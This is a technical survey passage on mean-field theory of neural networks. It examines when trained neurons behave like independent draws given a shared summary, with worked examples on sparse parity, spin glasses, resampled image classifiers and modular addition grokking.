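The XOR circuit was designed by hand. The main theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni describes which functions an infinitely wide network can learn in the mean-field regime, and this limits how complicated the summary has to be.

They measure a function's difficulty by its reduced entropy. Draw the weights of a network of width $N$ at random from the prior. The chance that its mean squared error is already at most $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with width, and the reduced entropy is the rate:

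$$s_\infty(\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\Big(-\frac1N\ln P_{\text{prior}}(\text{error}\le\varepsilon)\Big)$$

The rate is measured in nats per neuron, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the hand-solvable network, an error of at most 0.01 requires an average output of at least 0.9, which gives a rate of about 0.32 nats per neuron. A random network of 1,000 such neurons would meet this condition with a probability of about $10^{-138}$. The rate does not depend on the width, so for a given architecture and prior, it is a property of the function.

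The theorem concerns functions of $d$ bits and distinguishes quantities that grow like a fixed power of $d$, called polynomial, from quantities that grow faster, such as $2^d$. For a fixed depth, the following statements are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network learns the function from polynomially many examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
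- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it to small error.
- Its reduced entropy is polynomial.

Networks in the kernel regime do much worse, needing more than polynomially many examples even to learn some functions that small networks compute easily, such as parity (the XOR of many bits).

### Cloning a small network

Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small network implies a low reduced entropy by copying the small network into a wide one. They replace each neuron in a network of width $W$ with $m$ clones, so the wide network has width $N=Wm$. They also divide each hidden weight by $\sqrt m$, so the sum over the clones gives every neuron the same preactivation as before.

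Exact copies have probability zero under a Gaussian prior, so the proof allows small deviations. It also leaves most of the weights free. It constrains only about $d+W+1$ numbers per neuron: the incoming weights from the input, the average weight from each group of clones, and the outgoing weight. Within a group, the weights' differences from their average sum to zero, so their effects cancel as long as the clones' outputs agree.

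Constraining one standard Gaussian number to within 0.001 of a target near zero takes about 7.1 nats. With 20 input bits and a small network of 10 neurons, each neuron requires constraining 31 numbers, which takes about 220 nats, or somewhat more if the targets are large. Widening the network does not change this total, because the additional weights can take any value.

### Shrinking a wide network

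The opposite direction starts with an infinitely wide network of low reduced entropy and selects polynomially many of its neurons. A simple case shows why a few neurons can approximate infinitely many. Suppose a function is the average of the contributions of the neurons in one hidden layer, and each contribution is between $-1$ and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over $n$ randomly sampled neurons differs from the true average at a given input by more than 0.1 with probability at most $2e^{-n/200}$. There are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs of 100 bits, but with 16,000 neurons this probability is so small that the sampled average is probably within 0.1 of the true average at every input. The number of neurons needed grows with the number of input bits $d$ rather than with the number of possible inputs $2^d$.

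In deeper networks, the sampled neurons also have to give one another the right inputs. Vaintrob and Hänni split each layer's kernel into its eigenvectors, which are independent patterns across the inputs, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. An eigenvector is an active direction if its eigenvalue is at least a cutoff $\lambda_0$, and a lazy one otherwise. Activations lie between $-1$ and 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, and at most $1/\lambda_0$ directions can be active. With a cutoff of 0.01, there are at most 100 active directions, regardless of the width.

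The proof preserves the behaviour of the sampled neurons along the active directions and replaces what they learned along the lazy ones with fresh random noise from the prior. Deleting the lazy part would fail, because many weak directions can add up to substantial noise, which affects the activation function's output. For example, a threshold neuron whose preactivation is 0.5 above its threshold always outputs 1, but adding noise with standard deviation 1 reduces this to about 69% of the time.

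The key lemma shows that the substitution introduces little error. For any bounded quantity that depends on one input and doesn't change too sharply, the average changes by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ times a measure of how strongly the data act on the lazy directions. Low reduced entropy keeps that measure polynomial. But reducing this bound tenfold requires a cutoff 100 times lower, which allows up to 100 times as many active directions.

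The resulting small network agrees with the infinite one on every input to within a chosen tolerance. It has only polynomially many weights, so polynomially many examples are enough to ensure that a network that fits the training data well also fits new data well. This last step extends the result from which functions small networks can compute to what wide networks learn.

### What the theorem says about the summary

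A kernel over all inputs of 100 bits has about $10^{60}$ entries. The theorem implies that, for any function a small network can compute, a wide network needs only a tiny fraction of that information to produce its output. Polynomially many numbers are enough at any width, so the list of jobs doesn't have to grow as the network widens. The list can still be long enough to describe any circuit that a polynomial-size network of the given depth can carry out.

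A polynomial bound can still be enormous, because the exponents grow in proportion to the depth and the constants are impractical. If each layer added 3 to the exponent, for example, the bound for 100 bits would be $10^{12}$ at depth 2 and $10^{60}$ at depth 10. The theorem also assumes bounded activation functions, which exclude ReLU, and inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of $d$ bits. Its networks are samples from a posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent finds such networks. The independence of the neurons, which is used to justify the sampling, comes from earlier work on the infinite-width limit and is not proved by the theorem.

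The theorem also doesn't divide the summary into modules. For example, a small network can compute either of two functions of 100 bits. One adds a function of the first 50 bits to an unrelated function of the last 50, and the other mixes all the bits together at every step. The theorem doesn't distinguish between them. The active directions don't separate the two halves of the first function either, because an eigenvector can combine patterns from both halves. Vaintrob's further conjecture that large networks split into many small circuits therefore needs separate evidence.

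## When does the separation fail?

The cavity argument relies on each neuron's contribution being one of $N$ small terms, so that removing a neuron hardly changes the output. But training sometimes produces a network in which a handful of neurons compute the whole function, and removing one of them changes the output a great deal.

### Nine neurons out of 512

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* tests the independent-neuron theory on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 35 values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of four of them, equivalent to the XOR of four bits. The network has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and trains by gradient descent with added noise. The order parameter is the coefficient of the target function in the network's output. It is 0 if the network has learned nothing about the target and 1 if it has learned it fully.

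With few training examples, the coefficient stays at 0. It jumps once the number of examples passes a critical value, which the theory predicts approximately. In regression with a fixed kernel, the coefficient only rises smoothly. After the jump, the trained network's test error drops faster than the theory predicts.

The paper's explanation starts from the gradient. Apart from noise and weight decay, each training step changes the incoming weights of neuron $i$ in proportion to

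$$-\,a_i\sum_{x} r(x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

where $r(x)$ is the output minus the target. All neurons share the same $r$, but the other factors differ. A neuron that happens to start out slightly better aligned with the target gets a larger push, which aligns it further. As it improves the output, $r$ shrinks for every neuron. The remaining neurons then get a weaker push, and weight decay pulls them back towards zero. The paper calls this input feature selection, because the leading neurons end up with large weights on the four relevant inputs. In the trained network, 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target.

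Plain mean-field theory gives every neuron the same distribution and the same average push, so it weakens this feedback. With 100 training examples, a histogram of how strongly each neuron in the trained network couples to the target has a sharp peak at zero. With 1,000 examples, the histogram has long tails, but the theory still predicts a narrow one.

Specialisation also makes the working neurons more dependent. As in the hand-solvable network, if $K$ interchangeable contributions must add up to a fixed total, the correlation between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. This is about $-0.002$ if all 512 neurons contribute, but $-0.125$ if only nine do, and adding idle neurons to the layer doesn't weaken the correlation among those nine.

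### A repair with 35 more numbers

The paper repairs the theory by changing the prior on the weights. In the plain theory, weight decay penalises the weights on all 35 inputs equally. The repaired theory gives each input $j$ its own penalty strength $\rho_j$ and adjusts it until it agrees with the weights. In a wide layer the condition is approximately

$$\rho_j\approx\frac{1}{\langle w_j^2\rangle}$$

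where $\langle w_j^2\rangle$ is the mean square weight on input $j$. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination.

Suppose the weights start with a mean square of 1/35, so every $\rho_j$ is 35. If the mean square on one relevant input grows fourfold, its $\rho_j$ falls to 8.75. The weaker penalty lets those weights grow further, while the irrelevant inputs keep a strong penalty. This feedback resembles the way the few neurons build up a lead during training, although the theory describes only the final state.

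With this change, the predicted learning curves match the trained networks quantitatively. The paper also varied the noise and the number of examples together. The plain theory blurs and shifts the boundary between learning and not learning, while the repaired theory largely reproduces its position and sharpness. The repaired theory also reproduces a region where a moderate amount of noise reduces the number of examples needed.

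A theorem in the paper gives one reason for the improvement. With unlimited data, learning the product of $k$ out of $d$ inputs begins once the squared noise level falls below a threshold. This threshold scales as $1/\sqrt{dk}$ in the plain theory, but as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the repaired theory if the weights on the relevant inputs are already slightly larger than the others. The two scalings differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 6 for 35 inputs.

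The repaired theory assumes that the neurons are independent given the enlarged summary, which consists of the coefficients of the output and 35 penalty strengths $\rho_j$. The trained network uses ordinary weight decay and has no $\rho_j$. The theory matches the network's learning curves and the distributions of individual neurons, but dependent neurons could produce the same results, so the match does not show that the trained neurons are independent.

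There is also reason to doubt that the nine specialists are independent. If each of 512 neurons specialised independently with probability 9/512, the number of specialists would vary by about 3 from run to run. If each specialist contributed equally, the output would vary by about a third. Squared error penalises such variation, so the specialists have to compensate for one another, and knowing which inputs matter doesn't remove that dependence.

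The repair also depends on the task because it works input by input, which suits targets that depend on only a few inputs. If the relevant direction were spread evenly over all 35 inputs, every $\rho_j$ would be the same and the repair would have no basis for selecting some inputs over others.

### When a few specialists are cheaper

In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) use the probability that a random network drawn from the prior already matches the target to estimate when specialisation should occur. If the noise level is fixed, the number of examples needed to learn is at least proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. (The reduced entropy of Vaintrob and Hänni is the same kind of quantity, measured per neuron.) A random network could match the target in several ways, and the most probable one indicates what training will produce.

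Suppose a two-layer network has $d$ inputs, an S-shaped activation function and the $1/\sqrt N$ scaling. The target is a cubic polynomial of the input's position along one hidden direction, and $M$ neurons specialise by pointing along that direction.

1. Each incoming weight has prior variance $1/d$, so giving a neuron a weight of 1 along the direction costs $d/2$ nats. For $M$ neurons the cost is $Md/2$.
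2. The scaling gives each outgoing weight an effective prior variance of $1/N$. To produce an output of about 1, each specialist needs an outgoing weight of about $1/M$. The cost is $N/2M$ in total.
3. The sum $Md+N/M$, leaving out constants, is smallest at $M=\sqrt{N/d}$, where it is about $\sqrt{Nd}$.

If no neuron specialises, the penalty is of order $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the penalty is lowest with about ten specialised neurons, when it is in the low thousands, compared with a million with none. Specialisation stops lowering the penalty only when the number of neurons, $N$, exceeds about $d^5$, which is ten billion for 100 inputs. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the number of specialised neurons did grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$.

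With two hidden layers, of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$, a few first-layer neurons can instead specialise while every second-layer neuron shifts slightly towards the target. The table compares the costs for the same cubic target with $d=100$ and $N_2=400$, again without constants.

| Pattern | Cost | $N_1=25$ | $N_1=1{,}600$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neuron adapts | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A few second-layer neurons specialise | $\sqrt{N_2d}$ | 200 | 200 |
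| A few first-layer neurons specialise, all second-layer neurons shift | $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$ | 100 | 400 |

When the first layer is narrow, all the neurons in the second layer adapt weakly, each shifting by only about 0.1 with these numbers. Once $N_1$ exceeds about $\sqrt{N_2d}$, which is 200 here, it becomes more favorable for a few second-layer neurons to specialize. Rubin and colleagues observed this switch when they widened the first layer. The number of first-layer specialists initially grew like the cube root of $N_1$. Then specialists appeared in the second layer, and the first layer moved back towards its random distribution. So the mean-field picture can suit one layer of a network and fail in the next, and changing the width of one layer can reverse which layer it suits.

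These are estimates of how quantities scale, and Rubin and colleagues call their method heuristic. It replaces each layer's kernel with its average and assumes simple rules for how features pass from layer to layer. Their bound can also become uninformative under mean-field scaling, but the same sum still gives a useful estimate there. Dividing the output by $N$ raises the outgoing weights' term to $N^2/2M$, and the total is then smallest with $N/\sqrt d$ specialists. With 100 inputs, that is a tenth of the layer at any width. Because the specialists make up a fixed fraction of the layer, there is plenty of redundancy among them, so they share a job in Vaintrob's sense.

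### Why the activation function matters

That last calculation assumed that a neuron's activation is bounded. For ReLU neurons it can grow without limit, and the sum comes out differently.

Suppose a layer has output $\frac1N\sum a_iz_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on a single input, and the target is 1. Suppose also that the prior penalises each neuron by $a_i^2/2$ for its outgoing weight and $z_i^2/2$ for its activation. If all $N$ neurons contribute equally, the smallest total penalty is $N$, with $a_i=z_i=1$. If only one neuron contributes, the smallest penalty is also $N$, with $a=z=\sqrt N$, so the prior favours neither arrangement. But if activations can't exceed 1, a lone neuron needs an outgoing weight of $N$. Its penalty is then about $N^2/2$, far more than when all the neurons contribute equally.

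Equal penalties don't force ReLU networks to specialise. In the linear network solved by hand earlier, random variation in the weights makes the neurons more likely to share the output than to leave it to one neuron. An output of 0.9 lowers the log-probability by about $0.32N$ nats if all $N$ neurons contribute, compared with $0.9N$ nats if a single neuron produces it.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky worked out the outcome for classification under mean-field scaling, with a prior whose strength depends on the number of examples. They trained three networks on unrelated inputs, each randomly assigned to one of three classes. The linear network had 200 neurons per layer and was trained on 200 inputs, while the other two networks used 500 of each.

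| Activation function | How the neurons represent the classes |
|---|---|
| None (linear) | Every neuron responds to every class, with varying strength |
| S-shaped | Large groups of neurons respond to the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | Three neurons respond to one class each, and the rest carry little information about the task |

In the ReLU network, the three neurons have activations and outgoing weights of order $\sqrt N$, as in the calculation above. The same pattern appeared when van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained a ReLU network of 100 neurons on images of three handwritten digits, and it persisted on new images. Rubin and colleagues also found that, on a parity task, the number of specialists is fixed in their two-layer ReLU network but grows with width in the networks with an S-shaped activation function.

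In networks with S-shaped activation functions, the jobs that neurons take on can depend on details of the training setup. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks on three classes, setting the target output to 1 for the correct class and varying the target for the other two. At 0.1, the layer had six groups of neurons, one for each single class and one for each pair. At 0.5, the single-class groups were gone, and a small group that responded to all three classes had appeared.

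The posterior of the one-layer ReLU network is still formally a product with one factor per neuron, but the factors are no longer the same. We have to know which three neurons are the specialists, and those three account for most of what needs explaining. If we don't know which they are, the neurons are dependent in a way that pairwise tests would miss. If exactly one of 500 neurons responds to a given class, then once we find it, we know that none of the others does. This constraint creates a total correlation of only about 1.44 bits across the whole layer. Yet if each neuron took the role independently with probability 1/500, 37% of layers would have no neuron for that class, and only about a quarter would cover all three classes. Replacing the neurons with independent draws therefore reveals specialisation much more clearly than measuring the dependence between pairs.

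It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary practice. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found sparse and shared codes even without added noise, but they think their unusual weight decay, which depends on the size of the training set, is essential.

### Errors smaller than independent neurons would make

A network without specialists can lose independence in a milder way. In the hand-solvable network, gradient descent ends with an output of exactly 1, which is the target. The product of the two weights in each neuron then has a variance of 3, so 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution would give an output that is off by about 0.055. The trained network has no such error because its neurons' deviations cancel.

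Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, describe this cancellation for two-layer networks in general. They compare the trained neurons with independent twins of the kind used to prove propagation of chaos. The trained neurons respond to the network's actual output, so the gradient corrects the error that a finite set of starting weights causes. Nothing corrects this error in the twins, because they respond to the infinite-width output instead.

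Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden find that training shrinks the output error of a network of $n$ neurons from the $1/\sqrt n$ of independent neurons to about $1/n$. With 1,000 neurons, the error falls from about 0.03 to 0.001, up to constant factors. They call this effect self-healing. It requires a training time that grows faster than $\log n$, and the final population must still include neurons with every possible set of incoming weights. Their derivation is a physicist's argument, not a rigorous proof.

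Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) proved much of it in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*. Under any of several sets of conditions, the squared error late in training, averaged over time, is at most what one would get by redrawing all the neurons independently from their final distribution. If the infinitely wide network fits the training data exactly and its loss falls fast enough (faster than $t^{-4}$ is sufficient), the error eventually becomes negligible compared with $1/\sqrt n$. Even when the neurons start as independent draws from the final distribution, training reduces the error, and it can do so only by making the neurons dependent. The theorems take the width to infinity before the training time, so they don't cover a network of fixed width trained indefinitely.

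The experiments partly support the theory. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden trained networks of 16 to 256 neurons on a complicated function of five variables, and the squared error fell faster than $1/n$, the rate for independent neurons. When they used 10 and 25 variables, with S-shaped neurons and random batches of data, it fell only like $1/n$. The evidence for coordination in those cases is that the average signed error, over the region where the target was positive, also fell like $1/n$, while independent neurons would give $1/\sqrt n$.

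When neurons compensate for one another, the dependence between any two of them is very weak. Comparing the trained network's error with its error after redrawing every neuron can reveal this dependence. A large increase can mean that the neurons were compensating, but specialisation also increases the error. The distribution of the individual neurons' contributions distinguishes the two cases, because it has long tails only if some neurons have specialised.

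Random batches also make neurons dependent. Each step of stochastic gradient descent updates all the neurons using the same small sample of data, so they receive related random pushes. In Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's analysis, with the step size fixed, this noise outweighs the variation from the starting weights if the batch size grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The noise fades as the network fits its target, because the pushes are proportional to the remaining error. The sequence of batches is a suitable summary here. If every run uses the same batches in the same order, the pushes no longer vary at random, and the neurons should be about as independent as under ordinary gradient descent.

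### Many states without a common description

The magnet's spins become nearly independent once we know which of two states it is in. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass can have a very large number of states because its random couplings conflict. For example, suppose the couplings favor spins 1 and 2 pointing the same way, spins 2 and 3 pointing the same way, and spins 1 and 3 pointing opposite ways. No arrangement satisfies all three pairs, and six of the eight arrangements tie for best. Physicists call this frustration. In a large spin glass at low temperature, these conflicts leave many separate groups of configurations with comparable probability.

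The spins are still conditionally independent in a certain sense. Panchenko (2014), in *Structure of finite-RSB asymptotic Gibbs measures in the diluted spin glass models*, uses the following representation for very large systems. If we draw several configurations from the same system, spin $i$ in configuration $\ell$ is

$$\sigma_i^{\ell}=s(w,\,u_\ell,\,v_i,\,x_{i,\ell})$$

where all the arguments are independent random numbers and $s$ is a fixed function. Roughly, $w$ stands for randomness common to the whole system, $u_\ell$ for the state that the configuration belongs to, and $v_i$ for what is particular to the site of spin $i$. Once these are known, only $x_{i,\ell}$ is left, and it is separate for every spin. The representation follows from the symmetry between sites, so it is another free result, like de Finetti's theorem.

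The summary must be large because each state has its own pattern of spins, some pointing mostly up and others mostly down, which depends on the random couplings. Describing one state takes a separate average for every site, or 1,000 numbers for 1,000 spins. The overall magnetisation does not distinguish the states, because it is close to zero in all of them. Someone with a catalogue of the states could identify one by a short label, but each new set of couplings would need a new catalogue, so the label fails the requirement that one recipe should work in every system.

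The states do have an orderly arrangement. In the theory that Panchenko studies, they are the endpoints of a branching tree, and the similarity of two states depends on how far from the root their branches separate. The order parameter is therefore a function and not a number. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, it is the probability distribution of the overlap between two configurations,

$$q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i^{1}\sigma_i^{2}$$

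Panchenko mainly studies diluted models, where each spin interacts with only a few randomly chosen others. These models need a second function to describe the spins within each state. After slightly modifying the model, he proves that the expected structure holds for trees with finitely many levels. He leaves the general case open.

The overlap $q$ can also be used to test for dependence. For the Curie–Weiss magnet at coupling 1.5, two configurations of a large system have an overlap of about $0.74$ or $-0.74$. In a spin glass with many states, the overlap takes a range of values, however large the system. This range is direct evidence of dependence. If each spin is equally likely to be up or down, the average of $q^2$ equals the squared correlation between two spins, averaged over all pairs. Fixing the overall sign would remove the correlation in the magnet, but much of it would remain in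 the spin glass.

### Do trained networks behave like spin glasses?

A network can have many states without resembling a spin glass. Suppose a network computes the XOR of 16 bits and its first layer combines them in pairs. There are 2,027,025 ways to pair 16 bits, and different runs might settle on different ones. But 21 bits of information are enough to identify the pairing, and in every run we can find it by checking which two inputs each neuron reads. The neurons can be independent given that short summary.

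The posteriors that van Meegen and Sompolinsky studied also break into a huge number of disconnected branches. In the last hidden layer of their networks with S-shaped activation functions, and in their ReLU networks, a neuron keeps its code throughout a long sampling run because the configurations in between are too improbable. But the branches they describe differ only in which neurons have which code. Each code has the same number of neurons in every branch, so the summary doesn't need to record the branch. Their equations also allow other sets of codes, but the theory predicts that these are unlikely.

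Wide two-layer networks have a further protection because squared error is a convex function of the distribution of neurons, so at that level the loss landscape has no separate valleys. A rugged target function therefore doesn't have to produce a rugged training problem. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden used the energy of a spin glass as their test function, whose number of peaks, valleys and saddle points grows exponentially with its dimension, and the loss still fell without intermediate plateaus.

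Narrow or deep networks could still have spin-glass states, since the convexity argument does not apply to their layers as a whole. Simpler neural models do have them. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky cite earlier work on replica symmetry breaking, the technical name for this splitting into many states, in perceptrons whose weights can take only two values.

One could look for this failure in trained networks by measuring the similarity between runs. This requires either matching the neurons of each pair of networks, so that rearrangements don't count as differences, or comparing kernels, which don't depend on neuron order. If the similarity settles on one value as the width grows, there is a single state. A few distinct values would suggest a few alternative circuits, which a short label could identify. A broad spread that doesn't narrow with width would be the warning sign that the separation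 fails, especially if no simple property of the networks accounts for the spread.

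## Do the neurons of trained networks behave like independent draws?

If the neurons of a trained network are independent given a shared summary, the network should still work after they are replaced with new neurons, each drawn separately from the distribution that the summary implies. Researchers have tried this on a toy problem and on image classifiers. Others have predicted the distribution of a neuron's weights and compared it with many trained networks, or checked whether networks of different widths end up alike. Mean-field theory implies that the predicted distribution will match and that networks of different widths will end up alike, but either result could also hold for dependent neurons. All of the experiments concern independence across training runs.

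### Retraining neurons one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan trained a wide two-layer network on a target with two inputs, using an S-shaped activation function and unlimited data. Each hidden neuron has only two incoming weights, so the layer can be plotted as a cloud of points in a plane, one per neuron. After training, the cloud was shaped like a clover leaf, whereas in the kernel regime it would have remained a round Gaussian blob.

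They then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons separately. Each started from its own random weights and learned to fit the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. This is the cavity calculation done as an experiment. The new neurons never interact, so they are independent by construction. Together they formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had nearly the same loss as the original.

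Neurons trained only on the leftover error can rebuild the whole output, and the hand-solvable network shows why. Its output settles at 0.735 instead of the target of 1 because, at that point, the remaining error of 0.265 exactly balances the prior's pull on the average contribution. A new neuron trained on the same error therefore also contributes 0.735 on average.

As a control, Vaintrob and Greenspan used the wrong background, taken from a network closer to the kernel regime, and the new neurons did not line up with the background's own cloud. In the hand-solvable network, too, only a self-consistent background reproduces itself. If the background's output were 0.6, the error would be 0.4, and new neurons would contribute 2.22 on average instead of 0.6.

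The post compares the clouds by eye and gives no figures for the losses. A similar loss rules out specialisation in which a handful of neurons compute most of the function, but it is a weak test of milder dependence. In the hand-solvable network with 2,048 neurons, replacing the jointly trained neurons with independent draws raises the average squared error by only about 1%, since most of the error comes from the prior's pull. The swap is more informative when the original network fits its target almost perfectly, because the replacement then causes nearly all of the error measured after the swap.

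### Resampling an image classifier layer by layer

Replacing neurons is harder in a deep network. A neuron in the second layer has a weight for each neuron in the first, so its weights are meaningful only with the first layer from the same training run. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) use rotations to get around this in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*.

Suppose two runs end with the same kernel in some layer. The kernel's entries are inner products of activation vectors, and two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the second run's activations are $A\phi(x)$ where the first run's are $\phi(x)$, then rotating the next layer's weights in the same way leaves every preactivation unchanged:

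$$(Aw)\cdot(A\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The rainbow model assumes layers depend on one another only through such rotations. Given the earlier layers, a layer's neurons are then independent draws from one distribution, which is the same in every run once the rotation is undone. In the simplest version, this distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, so a single covariance matrix describes the layer.

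Guth and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on scattering networks. These are image classifiers with fixed spatial filters, so training adjusts only how the network mixes its channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. They took a network with seven hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, estimated each layer's covariance, and built a new network from the bottom up:

1. Draw the first layer's weights from a Gaussian with the estimated covariance.
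2. Run the training images through it and find the rotation that best aligns the new activations with those of the trained network.
3. Rotate the second layer's covariance to match, draw that layer's weights, and continue upwards.

At the largest width, the results on test images were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| All layers resampled | 85% |
| Hidden layers resampled, final classifier retrained | 89% |

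The resampled networks came closer to the trained ones as the width increased. Most methods that use comparable fixed features stay below 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the covariances carry something the network learned. However, Guth and colleagues also cite a fixed kernel, from an infinitely wide convolutional network, that reaches 90%, so high accuracy on this dataset doesn't require learned features.

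However, the swap nearly doubles the error rate, from 8% to 15%, and the rate is still 11% with a retrained classifier. Dependence between neurons could explain some of this increase, but so could a non-Gaussian weight distribution or inaccurate covariance estimates. One could separate these causes by pooling the actual neurons from many runs, undoing the rotations, and drawing replacements from the pool. This would preserve the shape of the distribution, so any remaining loss of accuracy would be stronger evidence of dependence.

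### How large is the rainbow summary?

The exchangeability theorems guarantee that the neurons in any small group are nearly independent given the layer's full empirical distribution. The rainbow model is a stronger claim because it replaces that distribution with a covariance matrix that is the same in every run up to rotation.

The covariance matrix is also simpler than its size suggests. In scattering networks with three hidden layers and a width of 128, a few directions had large variances that fell off exponentially, and the rest looked like the random noise of the starting weights. Guth and colleagues projected the weights onto the leading directions and found that about 30 were enough to keep the accuracy. Different runs shared these directions after alignment. A square layer of this width has 16,384 weights, while a covariance matrix confined to 30 directions takes 3,405 numbers to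 specify, still far more than the single number that summarizes a magnet.

Much of this structure comes from the images. Even without using the labels, the main directions of variation in the early layers' incoming activations predict the important weight directions almost as well as the trained weights do. The labels matter more in deeper layers. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the effective number of directions per layer rises with depth from about 10 to about 60.

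Guth and colleagues also followed the weights during training and found a likely reason why independent Gaussian draws work. Training stretched the whole population of neurons along the important directions and hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. The hand-solvable network behaves the same way under noise-free gradient descent. Neurons that start as independent Gaussian draws remain very nearly independent and Gaussian after a common stretch. In the scattering network, undoing the stretch approximately recovers the starting weights.

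### Where the Gaussian version breaks down

Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the trained weights are not exactly Gaussian. They divided out the estimated covariance and compared the spectrum of the remaining weights with that of a purely random matrix. The share of eigenvalues outside the expected range was 2% in the second layer, 4% in the fourth and 8% in the sixth, so the fit gets worse with depth.

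On ImageNet, the Gaussian version was inadequate at the widths used in practice. Guth and colleagues connect this with the many reports of single neurons in ImageNet networks that respond to recognisable objects or patterns. The Gaussian version fits scattering networks more easily because their spatial filters are fixed. An ordinary convolutional network learns filters tuned to particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian distribution can't produce. A mixture of several Gaussians might, which would amount to dividing the neurons among several roles.

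They also measured whether activations from different runs converge as networks get wider. They rotated each network's activations to best match those of a wide reference network, then measured the remaining distance. This distance shrank with width in every layer of the scattering networks and in most layers of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-18's last few layers, the error was still about as large as the activations at the greatest width they tried.

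Even full convergence would not establish that the neurons are independent. Guth and colleagues prove that rainbow networks converge, but note that the proof extends to dependent neurons as long as the distribution of weights across the layer converges. They also say they did not verify conditional independence beyond the Gaussian case.

### A predicted weight distribution for modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers $n$ and $m$ between 0 and $P-1$ and must output the remainder when $n+m$ is divided by $P$. Networks often memorise the training examples first and only much later, suddenly, begin to answer unseen ones correctly. Researchers call this grokking. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat this sudden improvement as a phase transition and derive the distribution of a single neuron's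 weights before, during and after it.

Their network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their weighted sums. A neuron has one incoming weight for each possible value of $n$ and of $m$. Suppose these weights follow waves with the same frequency $k$, namely $\cos(2\pi kn/P+\varphi)$ and $\cos(2\pi km/P+\psi)$. Squaring their sum produces the product of the two cosines, and

$$2\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi kn}{P}+\varphi\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi km}{P}+\psi\Big)=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k(n+m)}{P}+\varphi+\psi\Big)+\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k(n-m)}{P}+\varphi-\psi\Big)$$

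The first term on the right depends only on $n+m$ and has the same value when the sum wraps around. With matching outgoing weights, it gives the correct answer a high score. The second term and some other terms from the square are unwanted, but they depend on the neuron's phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$, so they largely cancel when many neurons with different phases add up. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later study, reverse-engineers networks of this general kind and describes the result as majority voting among waves. Voting requires many neurons per frequency, which is the redundancy that independent draws need.

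The theory reduces the shared summary to one number. Because the addition table is so symmetrical, the error that remains is always a multiple of the target, so it is enough to know the fraction $r$ that the network has not yet learned. Let $\Phi$ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, taken to be equal for both numbers. Its probability $p$ then satisfies approximately

$$-\ln p(\Phi)\approx P\Big(\Phi-\kappa\,\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3\Big),\qquad \kappa\propto\frac{r^2}{\sigma^4}$$

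where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\gamma$ sets the strength of an additional penalty on large weights. Ordinary weight decay gives the first term, which favours $\Phi=0$. The second rewards a neuron for using the same frequency for both numbers, and the third keeps that reward from growing without limit. For large enough $\kappa$, the expression has a second minimum at a positive $\Phi$. The neurons' typical strengths determine the network's output and therefore $r$, which closes the self-consistency loop.

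Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel solved the equations for $P=401$ and 1,000 neurons:

| Noise level $\sigma^2$ | Strength of a given frequency in the neurons' weights |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.227 | Near zero in almost all neurons |
| Between about 0.227 and 0.175 | Near zero in some neurons, large in others |
| Below about 0.175 | Large in almost all neurons |

The intermediate range exists because the error $r$ falls as some neurons adopt the frequency, which makes adopting it less favourable for the rest. Similarly, when steam condenses in a closed container, each droplet lowers the pressure and makes further condensation less favourable. Across this range, $r$ falls from 1 to about 0.7.

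The calculation is limited in two ways. The training set is the entire addition table, so the theory describes when the network learns the rule but not the gap between seen and unseen examples. The additional penalty is also unusual. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel chose it so that they could treat each frequency separately, although a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

### What the sampled networks confirm

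Vaintrob and Greenspan cite this theory as a complete account of the modular addition network, verified by experiment to very high precision. Vaintrob's post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critique of singular learning theory, also describes each neuron's weights as a random draw from a fixed distribution and treats this as confirmed. The 2023 paper supports a narrower claim. For modular addition, it solves the theory's equations numerically and notes that the solutions are consistent with the cosine-shaped weights from Andrey Gromov's earlier experiments. It tests the predicted distribution on networks trained on a different task.

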